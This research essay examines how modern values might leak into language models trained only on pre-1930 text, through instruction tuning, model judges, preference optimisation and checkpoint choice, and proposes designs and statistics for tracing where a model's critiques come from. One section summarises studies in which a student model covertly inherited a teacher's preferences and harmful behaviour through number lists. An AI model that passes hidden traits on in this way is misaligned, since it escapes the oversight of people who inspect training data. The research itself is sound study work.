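Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough correction for this: 1.7% for talkie, 3.0% for TypewriterLM and 1.5% for GPT-1900. If these models recalled leaked events as easily as genuine ones, these figures would be the share of later events that had left some trace in their training data. Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, which would make the true shares higher, while lucky guesses would make them lower. The event counts are also small, with talkie's 0.9% representing about nine events.

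Instruction tuning greatly improved talkie's recall of earlier events, and it also raised recall of later ones from 0.3% to 0.9%. The tuning may have helped the model express later knowledge it already had, or the modern models involved may have added some. The first possibility is a problem for any experiment with reasoning training, because practice on puzzles could make a model better at using everything it has read, including any modern opinions. The model would then become more critical even if the reasoning training contained nothing modern.

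Neither test measures values. Luo and colleagues point out that finding leaked values would require drawing out specific responses and judging them without an answer key.

### Instruction examples

A clean base model can acquire modern values when its developers teach it to answer questions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which concerns models for predicting financial returns, applies the cutoff to this stage as well. For any document *r*, it defines

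t(r) = max(t_pretraining(r), t_instruction(r))

Each term on the right is 1 if the document is in that set of training text and 0 if it isn't. t(r) must be 0 for a document from after the cutoff, so the document must be absent from both sets. A conversation about Queen Victoria that a modern model wrote in 2026 fails this standard even if it mentions nothing later than 1901.

GPT-1900's training was clearly not free of modern content, because a modern language model wrote its example answers. Levine and colleagues began more carefully with talkie, making question-and-answer pairs from old books with a regular structure, such as encyclopedias, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and collections of fables. One source was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859).

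These pairs keep modern opinions out, but they aren't morally neutral. Etiquette books prescribe how ladies, gentlemen and servants should behave. A model trained to answer questions from them may give the conventional advice of the time more confidently than the rest of its training text would justify. Recipes and dictionary entries carry less of this risk.

TypewriterLM's developers used a program that accepts an answer only if every word comes from one historical passage or from a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any numbers must also appear in the passage. The program allows small changes in word endings and repairs some scanning errors.

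This rule prevents an answer from mentioning the United Nations, but it doesn't ensure that the answer keeps the author's opinion. If the passage reads "It is just that women have no vote", changing "no" to "a" reverses the opinion, yet every word still passes the test. Copying complete sentences would be safer. The researchers did this for fifteen dialogues from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, using the speakers' own words as the replies.

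Modern models still helped prepare the examples. For a set of 1,000, a model judge ranked candidate answers on quality and on whether they made sense on their own. Claude Opus, a modern model from Anthropic, then wrote the questions, and people checked them for knowledge from after the period. The researchers trained TypewriterLM on this set to write questions, and a model judge selected 287,860 coherent question-answer pairs from the results.

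A modern question can affect what a model learns from a period answer. For a 1913 passage that defends colonial rule, Claude might ask "How did supporters of the empire justify it?" or "Is the empire just?" With the same passage as the answer, the first question teaches the model to report the defence as somebody's opinion, while the second teaches it to give the defence as its own answer.

The word rule seems to have done little harm to TypewriterLM's conversational ability. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, compared TypewriterLM's answers with GPT-1900's on 376 requests that made sense for the period. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the smaller set won 46.5% of the comparisons, and the version trained on the larger set won 42.0%. As a modern model, GPT-4o-mini may favour GPT-1900, whose training answers also came from a modern model.

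Ranke-4B's developers call their approach "uncontaminated bootstrapping". According to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the project's code repository, this means interfering as little as possible with the normative judgements a model acquired in pretraining. Göttlich and his co-authors write that they fine-tune only on texts available before the cutoff. But a commenter in another copy of the *History LLMs* discussion, who linked to the project's notes, summarized the method as "using GPT-5 and being careful". Both accounts could be true if GPT-5 only selected or rearranged period text, but if it wrote any of the examples, the model was not fine-tuned only on period text.

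Safety training could deliberately add modern values. Luo and colleagues plan to include warnings and guardrails in future releases because the model may produce offensive answers. A warning beside the chat window does not change the model, but training it to refuse racist requests would change the answers that a test of period values measures. Researchers would therefore need access to a version without that training.

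### Judges that score the answers

A judge can influence a model by scoring its answers, without writing any of its training text. The formal condition in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* covers documents but not scores, so a developer could satisfy it and still let a modern judge decide which answers the model learns to give.

After training talkie on the etiquette books and encyclopedias, Levine and colleagues used online direct preference optimization. Talkie wrote replies to each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared them, and training made the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. On prompts set aside for testing, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five.

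After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern web article. The judge was supposed to score whether replies followed instructions, but its formatting preferences also affected the result. A preference for balanced or egalitarian answers could affect the model in the same way. The developers acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic.

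They then fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve its conversation. This was another way modern opinions could enter the model. If Claude responded with polite surprise to a remark about women, talkie could have learned to expect surprise and soften its next reply.

A small preference can have a large effect. Suppose 5% of a model's replies about the household treat husband and wife as equals, and the judge prefers such replies to conventional ones in 55% of comparisons. Direct preference optimization has a setting, β, that controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and 0.1 is a common value. If training continues until it reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of an egalitarian reply are multiplied by

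(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β) = 1.22¹⁰ ≈ 7.4

The share of egalitarian replies rises from 5% to 28%. The effect would be smaller in real training, which usually stops well before the optimum, but the judge in this example also has only a slight preference, which developers might not notice after reading a few hundred of its decisions.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that modern language models used as judges tend to rate their own writing above other writing that human readers consider equally good. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour models trained on text from the judge or a closely related model. If Claude scored talkie's moral answers before and after reasoning training, it would be scoring a model that had learned partly from conversations with Claude.

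Many developers use a reward model instead of asking a chat model for ratings. A reward model is a language model that learns to score answers by training on a large set of comparisons, usually made by people. It can also inherit preferences from the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues found that reward models built from Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as ability and achievement, while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words about warmth and relationships. The difference remained when they trained both kinds on the same comparisons in the same way.

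Even if historians supplied all the comparisons, modern values could enter through a reward model first trained on the modern web. Its scores on questions the historians had not covered would depend partly on that earlier training.

### Hidden signals from a teacher

A modern model could teach a period model by writing worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The solutions contain only numbers and symbols, so they seem unable to carry opinions. Cloud and colleagues tested this assumption in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), using animal preferences.

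Researchers told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. In a similar experiment, models picked up harmful behaviour from number lists written by another model that had been trained to write insecure code.

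The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely related models. A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why. The numbers are invented:

1. Raising *b* makes the model more likely to name the owl. The teacher's *b* is 1 higher than the student's, and their *a* is the same.
2. Both parameters also affect the numbers the model writes. Raising *a* by 1 raises an output by 1, and raising *b* by 1 raises it by 0.5. The teacher's output is therefore 0.5 higher than the student's.
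3. Training closes the gap by changing each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output. It raises *a* by 0.4 and *b* by 0.2, which together raise the output by 0.5.

The student's *b* has risen, so the student names the owl more often, although the training text never mentioned owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a small enough training step. In a student that started from different random numbers, the parameters that affected the output would be the ones that made it name the owl only by chance. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 nano's number lists did not pass its preference to a Qwen model.

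A period model trained from scratch should therefore be fairly safe from this kind of transfer, because it shares no starting parameters with Claude or GPT-5. Sharing an architecture with a modern model isn't enough for the transfer to occur. TypewriterLM uses Llama 3's architecture and Ranke-4B uses Qwen3's, but both learned their parameters from historical text. The commenter who raised subliminal learning as a risk for Ranke-4B was probably right to worry about modern training examples, but the ordinary meaning of those examples is a more likely problem than subliminal learning.

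Later research supports part of this reassurance. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppresses it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to ordinary prose and made it work between different models. Prose may carry an attitude through the writer's choice of topics and approving words, and any model that reads English can learn from those.

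So worked solutions from a modern teacher model might be acceptable if they contain only equations. This would make distillation possible, which works better than reinforcement learning for small models. Having a simple program write the equations would still be safer. Explanations in sentences would be much riskier, even if they were only about arithmetic.

Period models can also be trained on text written by other period models, which may come from the same base model. TypewriterLM's question writer is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on Claude's questions. The questions it wrote became part of the training examples for another copy of that base model, so the first copy could pass on something it had learned from Claude. The risk is much smaller if the second copy is trained to produce only the answers, which came from period text.

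### Choosing the best of several models

A researcher can introduce modern values by deciding which model to keep. Suppose training on puzzles produces 64 saved versions of a model, known as checkpoints, without any modern involvement. A researcher then reads some answers from each and keeps the checkpoint whose answers seem wisest about women and empire.

The researcher's opinions can affect the result only by determining which of the 64 checkpoints is kept. Choosing one of *N* models passes on at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so this choice passes on at most 6 bits, which is far too little to convey an essay by Martin Luther King.

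Choosing one of 64 training runs adds at most six bits of information, but that can be enough to decide the outcome of an experiment. Suppose the runs are independent and each has a 1% chance of producing a model that firmly condemns the exclusion of women. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. A researcher who looks for such a model and keeps it will report a critical model nearly half the time, even though a single run rarely produces one. Choosing among checkpoints from one run would usually have a weaker effect, because they resemble one another.

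Repeating the choice raises the limit. If the researcher keeps training 64 new versions from the chosen model and choosing again, five rounds can pass on up to 30 bits, enough to make a result up to a billion times more likely than it would have been without the choices.

Judging individual training examples can pass on far more information. A decision to keep or discard an example carries at most one bit, but TypewriterLM's larger instruction set contains 287,860 examples that passed such a decision. A five-point rating carries up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so a judge that rates a thousand answers could in theory pass on about 2,300 bits. Most of this information will concern grammar or relevance, so these figures are only upper limits on how much could convey modern values.

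A program that checks arithmetic also makes thousands of decisions and so could pass on thousands of bits, but none of those decisions depend on anyone's moral views. If Frederick Douglass and George Fitzhugh had each written a checker for the problem about twelve yards of cloth, both checkers would have accepted "18 shillings" and rejected "17 shillings". The rewards would be identical, so the model couldn't learn from them which man had written the checker, though the wording of the problems may still carry values.

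This is the main reason to prefer puzzles to essays as training material for a period model. The advantage disappears if a researcher trains on puzzles and then picks the checkpoint with the most appealing moral answers. The researcher can avoid this by deciding in advance to keep the last checkpoint or the one with the best arithmetic score.

### Period models as judges

Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own period base models as judges instead of Claude. This would keep a modern model's preferences out of the scores. It would also keep out modern ideas of how a helpful assistant should write, which a filter for later facts can't remove.

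But a period judge would have preferences too. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that it would carry over values from its pretraining, here the values of 1930 or earlier. Suppose 5% of a model's replies criticize the exclusion of women, and a period judge prefers the conventional reply in 60% of comparisons. Under the same assumptions as before, the odds of a critical reply fall by a factor of (0.60/0.40)¹⁰ ≈ 58, and the share of critical replies drops from 5% to about 0.1%.

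The judge's verdict would also depend on how the developer prompted it. A base model would probably rate different answers higher when continuing a page from a suffragist newspaper than when continuing a bishop's sermon. A modern person still has to choose the text, so modern values can enter through that choice.

A period model would probably also be a poor judge of whether an argument follows. Even talkie-1930, the strongest of these models, did not do much better than guessing on the harder school science questions. Such a judge might reward long words and a confident tone. If it were trained on the same corpus as the model it was scoring, it would have learned from the same leaked documents, so it couldn't be relied on to reject the opinions in them.

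A period judge seems most useful for tasks with little moral content, such as deciding whether a reply about baking bread answers the question. Developers don't need a judge for instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. Luo and colleagues tested their models on IFEval, a benchmark with 25 kinds of these instructions, and developers could reward models for following similar ones. A program that counts sentences would give the same score to a three-sentence defence of the empire and a three-sentence attack on it.

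## How to test where a critique came from

A single critical answer isn't enough to tell whether the model repeated a suffragist, drew an inference, used a leaked document or was led by the prompt. Comparing several versions of one model can help, if the versions differ in ways that affect some of these origins and not others. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison on moral questions. The design proposed below combines methods from published work on data filtering, reinforcement learning and tracing model outputs.

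### Eight versions of one model

The researcher prepares two versions of the period corpus, one without its dissent and one without an equal amount of randomly chosen text of similar date and length. The random removal is a control, because losing any text can weaken a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a large-scale precedent for this kind of filtering. It trained matched models on 500 billion tokens with and without filtering, and its strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents.

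Each corpus produces a base model, and copies of each base model go through four treatments:

- no further training
- reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic, with a program that checks the answers
- reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of steps, with rewards assigned by coin toss
- reinforcement learning in which a modern model judges short essays on period controversies that don't appear in the test

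Comparing correct rewards with random rewards isolates the effect of being rewarded for right answers. Comparing random rewards with no training shows how much the model changes just from practising writing out solutions. Random rewards alone have improved some modern models' mathematics. Training with the essay judge allows modern values to influence the model directly. If models trained this way don't become more critical, the test is probably too insensitive to detect criticism from any source.

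Before asking the models any moral questions, researchers must check that those trained with correct rewards solve new puzzles better than those trained with random rewards. If they don't, the training has failed, as it did for GPT-1900, and the moral answers can't show the effect of better reasoning.

The two corpora matter because correct rewards could just make a model better at recalling dissent. The table's percentages are invented and show how often each version of the model might produce a critique under three explanations. Each cell lists the percentages for no training, random rewards and correct rewards, in that order.

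| Source of the rise | Full corpus | Dissent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger existing habits | 6, 13, 14 | 2, 7, 7 |
| Better recall of dissent | 6, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Inference from period premises | 6, 7, 15 | 1, 2, 9 |

When a model trained on the full corpus criticizes its era's values, it may be recalling period dissent better or inferring the critique itself, and the answers look the same either way. The two can be told apart only when the dissent is removed from the corpus. Even then, modern text that the filter missed could produce the result in the bottom row, so the design also needs a way to trace answers to documents.

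The researcher should keep the last checkpoint of every run, regardless of how it answers moral questions, and give all eight versions the same instruction examples, or none.

### Asking without suggesting the answer

Naming a debate in a prompt can be enough to make a model reproduce it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on text from before 1918. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models produced the antisemitic stereotype of the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote what looked like population analysis, with invented and contradictory numbers. Given the neutral newspaper opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. The neutral opening gave a better idea of how readily the model produces the period's hostile writing about Jews than the heading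 did, which showed only that it could.

The same precaution applies to criticism. A prompt headed "The Woman Question" is likely to produce polemic from both sides, because people used that phrase to name the dispute.

Yakura and colleagues have a useful rule for writing neutral items, which is to keep moral vocabulary out of the part of the sentence that the model receives. A 1969 survey asked whether it is wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage. Their version begins "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is", and the model completes the sentence with a judgment. Two of the researchers independently rated every candidate item for how far it raised a moral question and whether it would have made sense before 1930. They also pretested each item on the model and kept it only if the model responded with an evaluation instead of a description.

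An item on the vote could begin "That women have no vote for Parliament is" and let the model continue for several sentences. It should not begin "That a widow who pays rates has no vote is", because that gives the model half of the contradiction. Each model should answer every item both directly and after writing out its reasoning, to test whether longer thinking has an effect of its own.

The supposed speaker should also stay the same throughout the test. Underwood and colleagues specify a social position and date in their questions, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". A suitable frame here might be a letter to a provincial newspaper from a schoolmaster in 1912. This frame would introduce every item, as well as the separate questions that establish the model's initial positions on issues such as whether taxpayers should have a vote.

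### Scoring the answers

Scorers need to distinguish a consistency-based critique from a mere condemnation, and to record how the model resolves the conflict. These four answers are invented:

| Answer | Conflict named | Belief given up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a grievous wrong, and Parliament should be ashamed of it." | None | None | Condemnation only |
| "We tell the ratepayer that his shilling buys him a voice, and take his widow's shilling in silence. Let her vote." | Taxes and the vote | Women's exclusion | Critique |
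| "The widow pays and has no vote, so it cannot be payment that earns one. Let us take it from the labouring ratepayer too." | Taxes and the vote | Taxpayers' claim to vote | Conflict resolved against freedom |
| "The widow pays, but her sons vote on her behalf." | Taxes and the vote | None | Defence |

The second answer counts only if the same model had earlier affirmed the conflicting beliefs, including the one it now gives up. The scorer doesn't need to know whether it had, because a program can check the earlier answers afterwards.

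Scorers should work blind, with the answers shuffled and any sign of the models' corpus or training removed. Mixing in genuine passages by Mill and Fitzhugh would help check the scorers. If they can't tell that Mill exposes a contradiction and condemns the practice, or that Fitzhugh exposes one and defends the practice, their scores for the models mean little.

Human scorers will disagree, and the raw rate of agreement can hide how much. Suppose two scorers each mark 15% of answers as critiques and agree on 90% of all answers. If they had marked answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.61, which is respectable but much weaker than 90% suggests.

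#### A judge that plants and a judge that misreads

Modern models can score thousands of answers cheaply, and a judge used only for measurement can't change the model it measures. If its scores turn out to be bad, researchers can rescore the stored answers. But when a judge is used in training, its preferences alter the model's parameters, and rescoring can't undo that. The proposed design therefore uses a training judge in only one treatment.

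A measuring judge can still produce a false result. Suppose it recognizes 80% of genuine critiques and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. If 6% of a model's answers are genuine critiques, the judge reports

0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 9.5%

Now suppose that puzzle training leaves the true rate at 6% but makes the model write "but" and "therefore" more often, as Huan and colleagues found with "But" and "So" in a modern model's mathematical answers. If the judge treats these words as signs of an argument, it might wrongly flag 12% of the other 94% of answers. The reported rate would then rise by almost seven points, to 16.1%, even though the true rate had not changed.

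Human scorers should therefore check a random sample of outputs from every version of the model to estimate the judge's error rate for each one separately. Measuring the error rate only on the untrained model would not show whether it differs between versions.

The judge should not choose the test questions either. In their test of event recall, Luo and colleagues used the same Gemini model to select the events and score the answers, and they acknowledge that this biases the results towards events Gemini knows. A modern model that both picked the practices and scored the answers would favour practices that people argue about now.

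### Ruling out mere contrarianism

A model that has practised checking its work might object to everything. The test therefore needs to include practices that people approved of in 1913 and still approve of today, such as requiring witnesses to tell the truth, expecting parents to feed their children and making borrowers repay their debts.

Suppose correct rewards raise criticism of later-rejected practices from 6% to 15%, and criticism of these lasting practices from 2% to 11%. Both rise by nine points, so the model has become more critical in general, and the result is not evidence that it can tell a bad practice from a good one. If criticism of lasting practices rises only to 3%, a general increase in criticism doesn't explain the extra eight points on rejected practices.

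This check relies on modern opinion about which practices deserved to last, but that opinion only affects how the researcher interprets the answers and never reaches the model. A criticism of a lasting practice can also be correct. For example, a model might find a real inconsistency in how courts treated witnesses, and scorers should be able to record that.

The scores for conflicts resolved against freedom, as Fitzhugh and Taney did, provide another check. If critiques rise from 6% to 15% while resolutions against freedom rise from 5% to 14%, the model has become better at finding conflicts but has no tendency to resolve them as abolitionists or suffragists did. That would answer half of the original question, but a report that counted only the critiques would give a quite different impression.

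### What 200 prompts can show

Take the versions trained on the full corpus and give each 200 prompts. Suppose the untrained model produces 12 critiques (6%) and the model with correct rewards produces 30 (15%). The difference is nine points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary with a different set of prompts, is

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.030

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 3 to 15 points. Taken alone, this result suggests that the puzzle training worked.

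But suppose the model with random rewards produces 26 critiques (13%). Seven of the nine points then appeared without any reward for correct answers. The remaining two-point difference has an interval of about −5 to 9, so it provides no evidence that rewarding correct answers mattered, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 13% and 15% would require about 4,700 prompts for each version.

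These calculations treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both versions receive the same prompts. A paired analysis is usually more precise. Luo and colleagues compared models on the same benchmark questions using a paired method called McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two models differ. If eight prompts drew a critique from both the untrained model and the model trained with correct rewards, 22 from only the trained model, and four from only the untrained one, the interval for the nine-point difference narrows to about 4 to 14 points.

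Using several wordings of each question, by contrast, widens the interval. If the 200 prompts cover 40 practices in five wordings each, answers about the same practice will tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.5, the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67 independent ones. The unpaired interval for the apparent success then runs from about −1 to 19 points and includes zero. Adding practices would narrow it much more than adding wordings.

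#### Why more prompts are not enough

All these intervals describe one trained model of each kind. Repeating the training with different random choices would produce a different model. In Mao and colleagues' runs from a single copy of OLMo 2, final arithmetic scores differed by up to 29 points. Answers to moral questions, which the training doesn't reward, could vary at least as much.

Suppose the true critique rate averages about 14% and varies between runs with a known standard deviation of four percentage points. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference in critique rate between correct and random rewards.

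| Runs per treatment | Prompts per run | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | ±13 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | ±11 points |
| 5 | 200 | ±6 points |
| 10 | 200 | ±4 points |

Asking one pair of models 25 times as many questions barely reduces the margin of error, but doing five runs of each treatment more than halves it, even with only 200 prompts each.

Five is also the smallest number of matched pairs that can pass the usual 5% threshold in a simple exact test. If correct rewards made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either treatment, and all five would favour correct rewards with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. With four pairs, the lowest possible probability is 1/16, or about 6%. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind on five models, each paired with retrained versions that had the same starting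 parameters and the same order of training text.

Repeating only the reinforcement learning is enough to compare the treatments, but comparing the two corpora requires training several base models on each, which takes far more compute.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The comparisons concern averages, so the researcher would also want to know which documents an individual critique came from. Luo and colleagues found the probable sources of two leaked answers by hand. That is practical for a date or the name of a law, but harder for a moral argument, which has no such label to search for.

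#### Matching the words

OLMoTrace is a system from the Allen Institute for AI that finds stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it does this quickly. The system prepares an index in which every position in the training text appears in alphabetical order of the words that follow it, so all occurrences of a phrase sit next to one another. It then does the following:

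1. Find the longest matching stretch from each position in the answer.
2. Keep the stretches made up of the rarest words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' timing test, keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how much vocabulary they share with the whole exchange.

Text matching needs far less computing power than the other tracing methods. It took about 4.5 seconds per answer for a model with 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processors. TypewriterLM's corpus is about 85 times smaller, so half a terabyte should be enough if storage needs scale with corpus size.

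Searching the training data for phrases from the model's answer could quickly expose copying. If the answer about the widow's shilling shares a long and unusual phrase with a suffragist pamphlet, the model probably didn't invent it. A match with a document that mentions 1928 would point to leakage of later text into the training data.

Finding no match proves much less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages of more than 15, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared. A model's paraphrase of Mill would break the match in the same way, and so would scanning errors in the only copy of the pamphlet.

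Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as a cause. The sentence "taxation and representation go together" could appear in hundreds of period books even if no single one of them led the model to write it.

#### Estimating influence

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. They can connect an answer to a document that shares none of its wording. The estimate multiplies three things together:

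influence = (effect of each parameter on the answer) × (correction for curvature) × (document's push on each parameter)

In a model with two parameters, training on a pamphlet might raise the first by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.1. If each unit increase in the first raises the log-probability of the critical answer by 2, and each unit increase in the second raises it by 1, the pamphlet's influence before the curvature correction is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The correction accounts for how much changing each parameter would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training text. It is impossible to compute exactly for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

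*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two commercial models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers ranked five million documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the answers and intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample.

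The influential documents for mathematics tended to show how to solve a problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included formulas and code for calculating slopes. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents instead of looking up answers.

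If moral reasoning works similarly, an inferred critique would draw a little on many arguments from principle, including ones about tithes or tariffs, while a remembered critique would draw heavily on a few suffragist pamphlets. A researcher could look for this difference, but Ruis and colleagues studied only arithmetic, slopes and equations, and left out the models' later fine-tuning. Ranking all the training documents for one question takes about as much compute as training the model, so they examined a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They acknowledge that their results could also arise if the documents that mattered were too rare to appear in the sample, but they give good reasons to doubt this. A sample of the same size would cover nearly 5% of TypewriterLM's corpus, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

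Later experiments tested influence functions on cases where the right answer was known. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical construction or supported a fact, then tested whether influence functions picked out those sentences. Success depended heavily on the subject. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best figure was 35% with one corpus and 26% with another. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were less directly related, for example mentioning Paris but not France.

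One of their techniques would suit moral questions well. They ranked documents by each one's influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. A researcher could subtract a document's influence on "It is just that women have no vote" from its influence on "It is unjust that women have no vote". The two influences would largely cancel out for documents that merely discuss women and voting, leaving those that favour one verdict.

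*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could try several tracing methods and report only the one that supports the desired claim. A researcher who hopes to find moral inference should therefore name the methods before seeing any rankings and report the results from all of them.

#### Training again without the suspects

Influence scores only estimate what would happen if the documents were missing. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies of language models found these estimates can correspond only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data. The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the critique disappears.

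Dai and colleagues did this for 15 points of English grammar. For each one, they set aside every sentence that directly showed the rule and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained the model without these sentences. As a control, they separately retrained it without the same number of random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. For every rule and in all five models, accuracy fell more without the influential sentences than without the random ones. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

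They also chose the sentences with one set of test questions and measured the loss with another. A period study should likewise use half of its moral prompts to find the suspect sentences and the other half to measure the effect.

If removing the top-ranked suffragist passages ends the criticism of women's exclusion from voting, while removing random passages doesn't, the model was probably reproducing dissent from its training data. If the criticism persists, the researcher could instead remove passages that supply its premises, such as those arguing that taxpayers should vote. A model that had inferred its conclusion from that principle should then criticize the exclusion less often.

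Cost is the main obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about 140 billion tokens, which works out to 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 4,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed. Training five base models on each of two corpora would take about 42,000 hours and cost around $100,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour, before any reinforcement learning. A university group could perhaps afford to do this once, but not for every suspicious answer.

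It therefore makes sense to match text for every critique first, then estimate influence for a few dozen, and retrain only to settle the main result. A pilot could skip the second corpus and apply the four treatments to the existing TypewriterLM or talkie-1930. This would show whether criticism rises at all, but couldn't separate inference from better recall.

### Can anyone remove period dissent?

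The weakest part of the proposal is its dependence on a corpus without dissent from the period. Someone living now has to decide what counts as dissent, so modern judgement shapes the one corpus that was supposed to rule out other explanations.

A filter that removes dissent from the training corpus would work better if it covered criticism of any widely accepted practice, whether or not the critics later prevailed, than if it covered only criticism of practices that people now condemn. The narrower filter would delete attacks on slavery but keep attacks on vaccination and alcohol, as well as Fitzhugh's attack on wage labour. The resulting corpus would describe a society that argued freely about everything except the practices its descendants came to reject. No such society existed, and a model trained on this corpus might defend those practices more firmly than people did at the time.

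The test would depend mainly on a classifier that sorts passages in the training corpus by their stance on a practice. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) shows how this might be done. It checked a classifier of political stance against hand-labelled training documents, then applied it to whole corpora for eight policy issues. For a period corpus, historians could label several thousand passages as attacking, defending or merely describing a practice.

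The historians would still disagree about difficult cases. A novelist may describe a beaten servant with sympathy without ever writing that beating servants is wrong. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators reviewed sentences affected by modern training-text filters and marked 54 to keep because they expressed political viewpoints. One annotator described the effect of a removal as "loss of some political points of view".

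Varying the definition of dissent would show how much the results depend on it. One filter could remove only explicit calls for abolition or reform, and a stricter one could also remove sympathetic descriptions like the one in the novel. *Deep Ignorance* similarly compares models trained with filters of several strengths. If critiques fall towards zero as the filter gets stricter, the model was probably relying on dissent in its training data. If they level off well above zero, the exact definition matters less.

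#### Dissent inside its opponents' books

Defenders of a practice usually describe the criticism they are answering. Van Evrie in his preface and Taney in his opinion, for example, both concede part of the abolitionists' argument before rejecting the rest. Keeping both works leaves the abolitionists' inference in the corpus, stated by their opponents, but deleting them would remove important statements of the period's dominant beliefs.

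Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English web pages. They filter individual tokens, either replacing an unwanted passage with a blank marker or letting the model read the passage without training it to predict it. The period researcher could treat Van Evrie's concession this way and leave the rest of his preface unchanged.

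Rathi and Radford tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge. After whole-document filtering, their largest model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token filtering, it was only as good as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. But medicine has its own vocabulary, whereas critics and defenders of slavery both wrote about labour, liberty and God. A classifier for dissent would have to detect what a text argues, and would surely make more mistakes.

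Even a good classifier would miss a lot of dissenting text. Suppose dissent makes up 0.5% of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, or 270 million, and the classifier catches 95% of it. The remaining 13.5 million tokens would fill about a hundred books, though they would be only 0.025% of the corpus. That may be too little to matter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificial word problems, reinforcement learning could not build on a setting that made up only 0.1% of the training text. But their models were tiny, and larger models generally need fewer examples.

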